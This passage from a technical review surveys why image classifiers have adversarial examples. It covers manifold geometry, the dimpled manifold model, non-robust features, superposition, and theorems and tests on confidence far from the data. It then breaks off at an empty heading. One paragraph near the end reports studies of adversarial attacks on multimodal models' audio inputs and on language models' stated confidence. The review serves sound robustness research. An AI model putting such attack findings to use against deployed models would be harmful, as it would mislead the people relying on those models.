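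The ℓ∞ size of the off-manifold step shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√g, because the attacker can spread the same length over more values. The theorem's bound for on-manifold steps does not shrink in this way. But in Haldar and colleagues' simulations, the ℓ∞ size of on-manifold attacks also fell, because the surfaces were randomly oriented and a step along them changed many values too.

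The simulations held the intrinsic dimension at 100 and increased the ambient dimension. As it grew, a smaller share of each unrestricted attack lay along the manifold. The same would happen to random steps, so this trend alone does not show that attacks point off the manifold more than random steps do. Smaller initial weights and regularisation improved robustness only slightly, which suggests that leftover initial weights were not the main cause of this model's vulnerability.

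Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to handwritten digits. Three extra pixels on each side raise the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 and leave all distances between images unchanged. As the borders grew, the ℓ2 step needed to fool the network shrank at first and then levelled off. This agrees with the predicted trend, but every digit had the same border, so the borders contained none of the cluster-specific offsets in the theorem. Leftover initial weights, or the way a convolutional network handles borders, could explain the shorter steps instead.

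A test on photographs of dogs and churches avoided artificial borders. As the images grew from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels, the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. Networks trained on the larger images were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks of the same size. If a classifier first shrank each image to 64 × 64 by averaging neighbouring pixels, the larger images would be no easier to attack than the small ones, because an average can't change by more than the largest change to any of its pixels. The added vulnerability therefore comes from what the networks learned to do with the extra pixels.

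### Attack directions compared with chance

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured attack directions on data whose exact shape they knew. One class was a circle of radius 1 and the other a concentric circle of radius 3, with 1,000 training points on each. They added dimensions in which every point had the value zero. For trained networks, they measured the angle between a gradient attack of ℓ2 size 1 and the normal directions (those perpendicular to the circle).

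Between 88% and 97% of the attack steps lay within 10 degrees of the normal directions. The last column of the table gives the share expected for random steps, based on the same geometry that made random steps lead almost entirely off a 20-dimensional surface.

| Codimension | Attack steps within 10° | Random steps within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
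| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimension 1 and 10, the attacks were clearly biased towards the normal directions. At 100 they were barely distinguishable from random steps by this measure, and at 500 they were close to normal less often than random steps would be. High codimension is the relevant case for images, and there a figure of 93% is no evidence that attacks are biased towards leaving the data.

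Even the result at codimension 1 needs careful interpretation. The only normal direction in the plane runs along the radius, and a step outwards from the inner circle leads straight towards the other class. Any good classifier would be most sensitive in that direction. With more dimensions, the normal directions also include those that leave the plane, and the angle does not distinguish these from the radial direction.

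A second experiment on the circles gives better evidence about codimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions in which every training point was zero, so the circles and the distance between them stayed the same. The networks became steadily less robust as the number of dimensions grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the resulting adversarial examples correctly. The examples were made to fool the networks rather than this classifier, but the added dimensions cannot make it easier to fool, because moving an input into them adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point.

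Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also explain why training on points near the examples may leave gaps. They consider two parallel squares, one for each class, with training points close enough together that balls of radius 1 around them cover both squares. At codimension 500, these balls fill at most 0.6% of the region within distance 1 of the squares. Networks trained on attacks within the balls still had adversarial examples less than 1 away from test points, and these became easier to find as the codimension rose.

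### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes how training could bring the boundary so close to the data. In their picture, the images are points on a horizontal sheet inside a cube. The paper argues that training makes the boundary between two classes a second sheet lying almost on top of the first, rather than the vertical wall one might expect. Shallow dimples take this boundary below the examples of one class and above those of the other. Each training step pushes the boundary up or down near misclassified examples, first towards the data and then to the correct side of each example. The dimples can be shallow because the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction, and they are easier to form than a winding wall. An attacker therefore only has to move an image a short way up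 or down to get it across the boundary.

Researchers tested whether attack steps lead away from the data, using artificial images that lie on a 128-dimensional manifold in a 3,072-dimensional space. They divided the full length of each step by the length of its component along the manifold. For random steps, this ratio is about √(3,072/128) ≈ 4.9. When curved functions generated the images, the ratio for attack steps was 33 in one experiment and 18 in another, so those steps were much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random steps are.

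When the images lay on a flat subspace with a flat boundary between the classes, the ratio was 1.0001, meaning the attack stayed almost entirely on the manifold. Melamed and colleagues later proved that training on flat data from the usual initial weights must leave some slope perpendicular to the subspace. The two results are compatible if the slope along the subspace was about 70 times as steep as the perpendicular slope, or if the networks differed in some relevant way. Either way, training does not always produce a dimpled boundary.

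For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. They used about 16 dimensions for handwritten digits, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They then measured ordinary attacks and ran others that could move only along the approximate manifold.

| Data | Ratio for random steps | Ratio for attack steps | Length of on-manifold attacks relative to ordinary ones |
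|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

The attack steps were about as close to perpendicular to the manifold as random steps. Only CIFAR-10 had a higher ratio than chance, and the MNIST attacks leaned towards the manifold. Shamir and colleagues call a step mainly off-manifold if its ratio is above √2, or its angle is more than 45 degrees. That description of the steps is fair, but nearly every step in a high-dimensional space meets this standard.

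The last two columns agree closely, as they should if the boundary is flat. When a share s of the shortest step lies along the manifold, an attack restricted to the manifold must be 1/s times as long, and the on-manifold part of an ordinary attack should produce a share s² of the change in the logits. This predicts 7%, 3% and 3% for the three datasets, and Shamir and colleagues measured 8%, 4% and 2%. The three results therefore reflect the same fact and should not count as independent confirmations.

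Moving an image off the manifold would not change the output of an ideal classifier, as with the first classifier in the plane. But the trained networks were about as sensitive to an average direction off the manifold as to an average one along it. Since there are far more directions off the manifold, they account for most of the vulnerability. If the networks had not been sensitive to them, attackers would have needed steps about four to six times as long.

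Shamir and colleagues also measured the distance from 100 CIFAR-10 images to the boundary during training. It fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stayed roughly level. This fits a boundary that first approaches the data and then forms dimples. But a boundary that approached the images from within the manifold could produce a similar curve, because distance alone does not reveal the boundary's shape. A later version of *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* shows the two phases directly for small networks trained on a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions.

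### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Attackers restricted to the manifold needed longer steps, but they still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, their successful steps averaged 1.87 in length, only slightly more than the 1.74 that results from changing every color value by 8/255. On handwritten digits, such steps often changed what the picture showed. One attack turned a 7 into a 9 by drawing a loop at the top. Haldar and colleagues call such attacks "natural" because they would mislead a person as well.

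The ImageNet results are harder to dismiss in this way. On-manifold attacks needed an average length of 0.85, or about half a brightness level out of 255 for each of the 150,528 values. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this size are too small to notice. So an ImageNet network that ignored every direction off the approximate manifold would still have adversarial examples. These examples may not lie on the true manifold, however, because an autoencoder with 3,584 dimensions probably allows many directions in which real photographs do not vary, and a straight step also leaves a curved surface.

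The two-spheres experiment avoids that uncertainty because every attacked point stayed on its sphere, which is exactly defined. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues hold that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors. If so, more or better training data should make them rarer, because they occur where real examples could appear. Such data might not reduce errors off the manifold, where real examples never appear.

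### Perturbations that carry information about real images

The perturbations that make a classifier confident off the data can contain useful information about real images, which suggests that this confidence is not meaningless. In an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to make an adversarial version of every training image. Each class was always changed to the same new class, so that birds became "cats", cats became "deer", and so on. They gave each altered image its new label and trained a second network on these images alone. To a person, every label was wrong, yet the second network correctly classified a large share of ordinary test images, including cats.

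Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. The perturbation that makes the first network classify a bird as a cat adds patterns that real cats also have, and the second network learned to recognise cats by those patterns. If so, the first network's confidence in the altered image reflects a real regularity in the data. This counts against Tanay and Griffin's conjecture that overfitting is the main cause of such errors in deep networks, because patterns that only fit noise in the training set would not help with new images.

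Shamir and colleagues offer a different explanation. In a version with two classes, suppose cats lie at position 1 and birds at position −1, all at height 0, and the first network's boundary passes 0.1 below the cats and 0.1 above the birds. The attack moves cats down to height −0.2 and labels them "bird", and moves birds up to height 0.2 and labels them "cat". If the second network's boundary passes 0.1 above the shifted cats and 0.1 below the shifted birds, it lies at height −0.1 near the cats and 0.1 near the birds, where the first network's boundary was. The second network therefore classifies real cats and birds correctly.

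However, other boundaries also fit the altered images. The straight boundary with the widest margin separates them mainly by position, and it would label real cats as birds. The explanation therefore works only if the second network's boundary first moves close to the sheet of images, as it does in the model. Shamir and colleagues note that their account does not necessarily contradict the one based on features. Training the second network on only the off-manifold part of each perturbation could distinguish the two. If faint patterns in real images are responsible and the autoencoder captures them, performance on ordinary images should fall sharply.

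### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a cause inside the network. They assume that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can represent many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Ordinary inputs contain few features at once, so the features interfere little with each other, and negative biases can filter out much of the interference.

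An attacker can change a network's reading of one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, with directions chosen at random. Two features then typically overlap by about 1/√20 ≈ 0.22. If the attacker spreads a step over the other 99 features in proportion to their overlap with the target feature, the reading of the target changes by about √(99/20) ≈ 2.2 times the length of the step, ignoring biases. A step of the same length in the target feature alone changes the reading by only that length.

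Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to attacks of 10% of the input's length. Vulnerability dropped only at the point where networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

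Changing how rare the features are also changes the test inputs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make attacks harder. To test the opposite direction, they adversarially trained networks on the same kind of data and found that this reduced superposition. In the networks they examined closely, the average interference was about half as large.

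In these small networks, the attack also moves inputs away from typical data. When each of the 100 features is present one time in ten, an input contains about 10 of them, and an attack that slightly activates dozens of others creates a combination that almost never occurs. Superposition can therefore explain why a network responds wrongly to inputs outside the typical data, as well as being a rival to explanations based on the shape of the data.

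The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths on ImageNet images. They measured how well a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, could reconstruct each network's activations. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, as one would expect if they have less superposition. But adversarial training may also make a network stop using faint patterns. This would leave fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not overlap between features had caused the original vulnerability. Deciding between these explanations requires changing superposition directly in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

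## Theorems and tests of confidence outside the data

When an image is moved out of the data region, a classifier can still be confident and right, as it usually is for a photograph with a little camera noise. It can also be unsure and spread its probability over several classes, which at least gives a warning, or it can be confident and wrong. Calling confidence "meaningless" outside the data does not predict which will happen. Very far from the data, ReLU networks become almost certain of some class, which is simple to prove. Adversarial examples lie close to the data, so they need a separate argument.

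### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that a ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, each logit is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant). A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive units, so it divides input space into finitely many regions, with one affine function per logit in each. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

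Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The point αx moves along a ray from the origin, which for images is the all-black picture. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't return to a region it has left. There are only finitely many, so it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the logit of class k is

α(v_k·x) + a_k,

where v_k is the list of weights for class k and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest value of v_k·x pulls ahead of every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to α. The softmax function turns this growing gap into a probability that tends to 1.

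The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest v_k·x. In the first classifier in the plane, where the logit gap is 3x, a tie occurs on the vertical rays, where the gap stays at zero and the confidence at 50%. On the almost vertical ray through (0.01, 1), the confidence still passes 90% after about 73 units. Ties affect a negligible share of directions unless two classes have identical weights throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

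The proof also covers convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the high confidence further from the data.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. They compare an input with stored training examples, and each example adds to the logits in proportion to exp(−γr²), where r is its distance from the input and γ controls how quickly its influence fades. If every training example is at least r away, no two logits differ by more than

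A·exp(−γr²),

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients. With ten classes, A = 100 and γ = 1, this falls below ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 at a distance of 2.64. Beyond that, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11%.

Bayesian ReLU networks average predictions over a range of plausible weights instead of using a single value for each weight. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain that along a ray both the average logit gap and its standard deviation grow in proportion to α. With two classes, the confidence therefore tends to a constant below 1. Their approximate formula gives 83% if the standard deviation equals the average gap, but more than 99.9999% if it is a tenth of the gap. Their remedy adds infinitely many ReLU features, which makes the variance grow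 with α³. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average gap, so the prediction tends to uniform.

A density model can also lower a network's confidence far from the data. *PRESCRIBE*, a 2025 method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, fits one to a ReLU network's internal features. As an input moves outward along almost any ray, its features grow without limit and leave the region where the density is high. *PRESCRIBE* shows that the evidence for any prediction then tends to zero.

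### What the theorem leaves out

Pixel values are bounded, so every valid 32×32 colour image lies within 55.4 of the all-black one. The theorem doesn't give the distance at which the last region begins. To measure how far they had to go, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For their CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which takes most pixel values far above the permitted maximum of 1.

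They then clipped the brightened noise back into the valid range. On each of four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. At a brightening factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, so the pictures are mostly white with scattered coloured dots. Overconfidence therefore also occurs inside the cube, although the theorem does not guarantee it there.

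Some inputs outside image recognition, such as time in a model of disease progression, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour within a few years of the last observations.

The theorem also depends on the network's design. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that it does not automatically extend to smooth activation functions such as GELU. A measured GELU network kept diverging on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, may prevent this divergence, and *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence. In a two-class network, a logit gap that levels off at 5 leaves the confidence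 at 99.3% however far the input moves.

For adversarial examples, the theorem's more important limitation is that it concerns points far from the data. Both classifiers in the plane satisfy it, but only the second has adversarial examples. A network that became unsure far from its training images could still make confident errors close to them.

### The uncertain band beside the boundary

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its logit gap changes at a constant rate near an image. If the gap is g at the image and the attacker moves in the direction that reduces it fastest, after a distance t the gap is

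g − st,

where s is the change per unit of distance. Either class reaches 90% confidence when it leads by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The stretch in which neither class does is therefore 2 ln 9/s, or about 4.4/s, wide.

At the point (2, 0), the second classifier in the plane has a gap of 6, which falls by 60 for each unit moved downward. The classifier is confident and right for the first 0.063 units, uncertain for the next 0.073, and confident and wrong after 0.137. The first classifier's gap changes by only 3 per unit, so its uncertain band is 1.46 units wide. A steeper slope brings the boundary closer and narrows the uncertain band around it.

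A network that starts at 99% confidence has an initial gap of 4.6, so the boundary is 4.6/s away. Reaching 90% confidence in the wrong class takes a distance of 6.8/s, which is 48% further. This extra distance is proportionally smaller when the starting confidence is higher. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence of 99.96% for a ResNet-50 network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If we treat that as a two-class problem, the gap is 7.8, and 90% confidence in the wrong class is 28% further away than the boundary. Few ordinary images start near the boundary. On the three datasets in *ADS-C*, 2.4% to 13.4% of inputs had a gap below 1.

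The confidence also gives little warning on the way. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, derive a formula for how much a small step changes a network's output probabilities. With two classes and a step of length t in the steepest direction, the change is about

½p(1 − p)(st)²,

where p is the probability of either class and the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 at 99% confidence and 0.25 at the boundary. The same short step therefore changes the output about 25 times as much at the boundary as at the original image.

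In 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically changes the gap only 1/55 as much as a chosen step of the same length, so the classifier usually remains confident and right. In this local picture, all three outcomes can occur at the same distance from the data, depending only on the direction.

The calculation assumes that the slope is constant across the band and that other classes hold little of the probability. A roughly constant slope is plausible because Goodfellow and colleagues observed that wrong answers fill long unbroken stretches along the attack direction. A weaker result needs neither assumption. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves that a prediction can change only if the logit vector moves by at least the gap between the top two logits divided by √2. For a gap of 4.6, that minimum is 3.25.

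### The panda and the fooling images

The best-known picture of an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper. An ImageNet network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of about one brightness level out of 255 in each colour value, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change moved the image out of a region where the network's confidence is low and into one where its confidence in the wrong label is high.

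In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images without starting from real photographs. When they evolved regular patterns instead of mutating individual pixels, the median confidence on ImageNet rose from 22% to 88%. They also retrained a digit network with fooling images as an extra class, but they still found new patterns that it classified as a digit with 99.99% confidence.

Fooling images are evidence of high confidence inside the cube, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Unlike the panda example, they do not show that a region classified with high confidence as the wrong class passes close to a real photograph. The failed retraining suggests that training on examples of meaningless images is a poor substitute for covering the whole space around the data.

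### Training for low confidence on noise

To reduce confidence across more of the space outside the data, Hein and colleagues trained on batches that were half ordinary images and half noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, and then blurred it. Training penalised high confidence in any class on these noise images. In a stronger version, called ACET, they searched within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the point where the classifier was most confident, and penalised the confidence there.

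The table shows the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs from 100 other classes. "Attacked noise" is noise that an attacker has changed to raise the network's confidence. The attacks on test images allowed perturbations of ℓ∞ size up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit.

| Inputs | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
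|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacked noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacked test images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Training on noise removed the network's confidence on similar noise, but an attacker could easily restore it by changing the noise slightly. ACET prevented this without increasing the test error. Neither method made the network less confident about CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble its training data far more than noise does.

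The drop to 63.3% on attacked test images is notable because ACET never saw such images in training, but its usefulness is limited because confidence alone can't distinguish attacked images from unattacked ones. When one of each is picked at random, the attacked image has the higher confidence about half the time, compared with about 97% of the time under ordinary training.

ACET also left the limiting behaviour unchanged, as the theorem implies. It raised the median brightening factor needed for 99.9% confidence on noise from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, and to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for handwritten digits, but both factors were still finite.

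### Guarantees of low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the classifier itself. They fitted one density model to the training images and another to a large collection of varied images from the web. Each model is a mixture of 100 Gaussian clusters. The combined classifier gives class k the probability

w·q_k + (1 − w)/M,

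where q_k is the network's own probability for the class, M is the number of classes, and w is the training density divided by the sum of the two densities. The clusters for the varied images are at least twice as wide, so their density falls more slowly with distance. Far from the data w tends to zero, and the prediction tends to uniform even if the network itself is certain.

The formula also limits confidence across a whole neighbourhood. With ten classes, the confidence can't exceed 11% if the density for varied images is at least 89 times the training density. For each of 200 random noise images, Meinke and Hein calculated the largest neighbourhood in which the 11% limit must hold, measuring distance on a scale adapted to how the training images vary. They then attacked several classifiers inside these neighbourhoods, with 50 restarts of 500 steps each.

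An attack counted as successful if it raised the confidence above that of the median test image. Attacks succeeded for every noise image against ordinary networks on all five datasets, and for none against the new classifier. They also succeeded every time against networks trained for low confidence on the web images without a worst-case search. ACET did almost as well as the new classifier, with attack success rates of at most 3.5%, but it offers no guarantee.

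With the guarantee, test error rose slightly, from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. None of the guaranteed neighbourhoods contained a training or test image. However, 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images received less than 11% confidence, so the density models sometimes treated real examples as outside the data.

The combined classifier cannot correct the network's wrong labels on adversarial examples, because the formula adds the same amount to every class and leaves their order unchanged. The density models can at best lower the confidence in a wrong label, and they usually don't do so close to the data.

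Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the guarantee closer to realistic images. They replaced the densities with a second network that estimates the probability that an image belongs to the task at all. For this smaller network, they calculated upper and lower limits for every unit, layer by layer, under all changes of ℓ∞ size up to 0.01. If the probability can't exceed P, the final confidence with K classes is at most

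P(K − 1)/K + 1/K.

The second network's last layer has only negative weights. Its inputs come from ReLU units, so they can't be negative, and as they grow along a ray, they push P towards zero. This also removes the overconfidence far from the data.

The method was applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.0% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network's. In 53.3% of pairs of a random test image and a random house number, it guaranteed that the classifier would be more confident about the test image than about the worst altered version of the house number. Under actual attack, an ordinary network was more confident about the test image in only 0.3% of pairs. For a classifier of nine kinds of animals, the guarantee covered between 57.5% and 67.4% of pairs when photographs of flowers, aircraft and cars took the place of house numbers. For CIFAR-100, it covered only 19.7% of pairs with house numbers.

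Meinke and colleagues also attacked a retrained version of ACET within the same limit. The network was more confident on a CIFAR-10 test image than on an attacked house number in only 4.6% of pairs. Low confidence under one attack can therefore be misleading. All these guarantees concern images from outside the task, such as a house number altered so that the network classifies it as a cat. They don't cover the cat photographs that an ordinary adversarial attack starts from.

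### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests clearly show the difference between remote and nearby inputs. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) retested earlier methods on ResNet18 networks along with their own. Their method compresses the training images, finds places where the compressed data changes direction sharply, and decodes points from there into ambiguous images. It then trains the classifier to assign equal confidence to every class on these images.

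The table gives the mean confidence for CIFAR-10. The third column is the version of Meinke and Hein's classifier that uses web images.

| Inputs | Ordinary training | ACET | Meinke and Hein | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 98.0% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| SVHN | 84.2% | 82.2% | 76.5% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Uniform noise | 87.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
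| Attacked noise | 98.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26.4% |
| Attacks near test images | 95.5% | 26.3% | 98.0% | 57.7% |

Meinke and Hein's classifier has the lowest possible confidence on uniform noise and on attacked noise, but a mean of 75% on noise made by shuffling and blurring the pixels of test images. On attacks near test images, its confidence is the highest in the table. Tang and colleagues' method lowers confidence both on noise and near test images, but raises the test error from 5.8% to 7.5%. ACET's confidence is lower still, at 26.3%, though the stronger attacks on it by Meinke and colleagues are a reason to treat that figure with caution.

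Classifiers are sometimes much less confident on unfamiliar images. An ordinary ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet had a mean confidence of 79.7% on its own test images but only 36% to 48% on five other collections of photographs. ImageNet's many classes may make moderate confidence easier to reach. These photographs were also unaltered, whereas attackers choose inputs that produce high confidence.

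Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The networks tended to be more confident on attacked images than on clean ones, with the clean image receiving higher confidence in only 37% of pairs. On unaltered test images, which lie within the data region, confidence did help distinguish right from wrong predictions. A correct prediction had higher confidence than an incorrect one in 92% of pairs.

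Another check tested whether predictions survived mild changes, such as a slight rotation, blur or extra noise. Attacked images changed class more easily than clean ones, which distinguished the two in 83% of pairs. An attacked image can therefore be classified with very high confidence and still lie near an edge of the wrong class's region. An attacker who knows about the check can search for more stable errors, but then succeeds much less often.

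The same pattern appears in larger systems, although "confidence" means something different there. *SoundBreak* (2026) describes attacks that alter only the audio input of models that also process video and text. On one benchmark the attacks succeeded 96% of the time, while the average probability the models assigned to each word or word fragment they generated fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the confidence that language models state in words. Attacks on the text often changed between half and all of the answers, but rarely cut the stated confidence by more than half, even though they were designed to lower it.

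## Measurements of how real image classes fill space

The theorems about every possible classifier reach opposite conclusions for spread-out classes and for small, well-separated ones. Which conclusion applies to photographs depends on how real image classes fill the cube of possible inputs. Researchers have measured this in several ways, starting with the number of dimensions in which images vary.

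### Intrinsic dimension

Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of seven image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. In a plane, the tenth-nearest neighbour is therefore about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far away as the nearest one. In 20 dimensions it is only 10^(1/20) ≈ 1.12 times as far. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

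d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(T_k/T_j)),

where the average runs over all images and over every j below a chosen k.

With k between 3 and 20, the estimated intrinsic dimension was 7 to 13 for MNIST, 9 to 19 for SVHN, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, but its estimated intrinsic dimension is at most twice as high, so nearly all the additional dimensions add to the codimension.

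To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a generative network to make pictures of dogs, varying only ten of its inputs, and the dimension estimates settled near 10. This supports the method for low dimensions, but such estimators are known to underestimate high ones.

A newer method gives much higher figures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so near the data its corrections point back towards the data manifold. The number of independent directions among many such corrections estimates the codimension, and the number of remaining directions estimates the intrinsic dimension. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), this method gives 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) also found large differences between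 classes with a similar method.

Recent estimates for photographs have stayed closer to the old ones. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports 16 to 34 dimensions for birds and cats in CIFAR-10, and 21 to 59 for koalas and butterflies in ImageNet, depending on the estimator.

The methods' dimension estimates for digits differ by a factor of about ten. But even if digits had 152 dimensions out of 784, the part of a random step that leads off the data would be 90% as long as the step itself.

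### The volume of an image class

An exact surface has no volume, but real classes have some thickness because of noise and fine detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much volume they fill, using three collections of large pictures:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the classifier has to identify the generator.

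They shrank the same pictures to several sizes, so the subject matter stayed the same while the number of values changed.

For each class, they first found its principal components. These are perpendicular directions, beginning with the one in which the images vary most and continuing with the one that has the most remaining variation. They then measured the range of the images along each direction and multiplied the ranges. The result is the volume of a tilted box that contains every image of the class. They expressed this volume as a rate,

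λ = −ln(volume)/n,

where n is the number of values in an image. The volume is then e^(−λn), and the typical side of the box (the geometric mean of all its sides) has length e^(−λ). The full cube has λ = 0.

| Data | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, class average | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, class average | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
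| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, class average | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of a class's box shrank from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.054 at 96×96, and the box's volume fell from about 10^(−1,067) to about 10^(−35,000). By this measure, the classes are strongly localized, and more so at higher resolution.

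Such values empty the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues, which weakens as the peak density of a class rises. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a peak density of at least e^(λn). For steps with mean squared error γ, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images is then at most

1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)),

which is useful only if γ is roughly λ/π or more. With λ = 0.80, this means a mean squared error of 0.25, or a step of length 28 at 32×32. Two images of random static are only 22.6 apart. The attacks in the same study needed errors of around 10^(−4) or less.

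One weakness of the λ estimate is that it relies on altered copies of photographs. A 96×96 image has 27,648 values, and the box has no volume unless a class has more images than that. A VegSeed class has 300, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave at least 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class.

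When a sample has barely more images than dimensions, it always varies little in some directions by chance, even if the class varies equally in all of them. For 30,000 independent points from a Gaussian cluster, the standard formula for this effect gives an error in λ of about 0.03 in 3,072 dimensions and 0.39 in 27,648. Copies of 300 photographs are far from independent, so the error for VegSeed is probably larger. Part of the rise from 0.80 to 2.91 is therefore an artefact. But a box around a curved or scattered class contains a lot of empty space, which makes λ too low.

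None of this rescues the guarantee. For steps with a mean squared error of 10^(−4) at 32×32, λ would have to be below 0.001.

The rows for all classes together show why small volume is weak evidence that robust classifiers exist. In ResynthDB, λ for a single class is only 0.11 to 0.24 higher than for the whole collection. Most of the smallness is common to all pictures, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If every pixel were a copy of its neighbour, the volume would be zero, but the classes could still overlap, and robustness also requires distance between them.

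### Distances between classes

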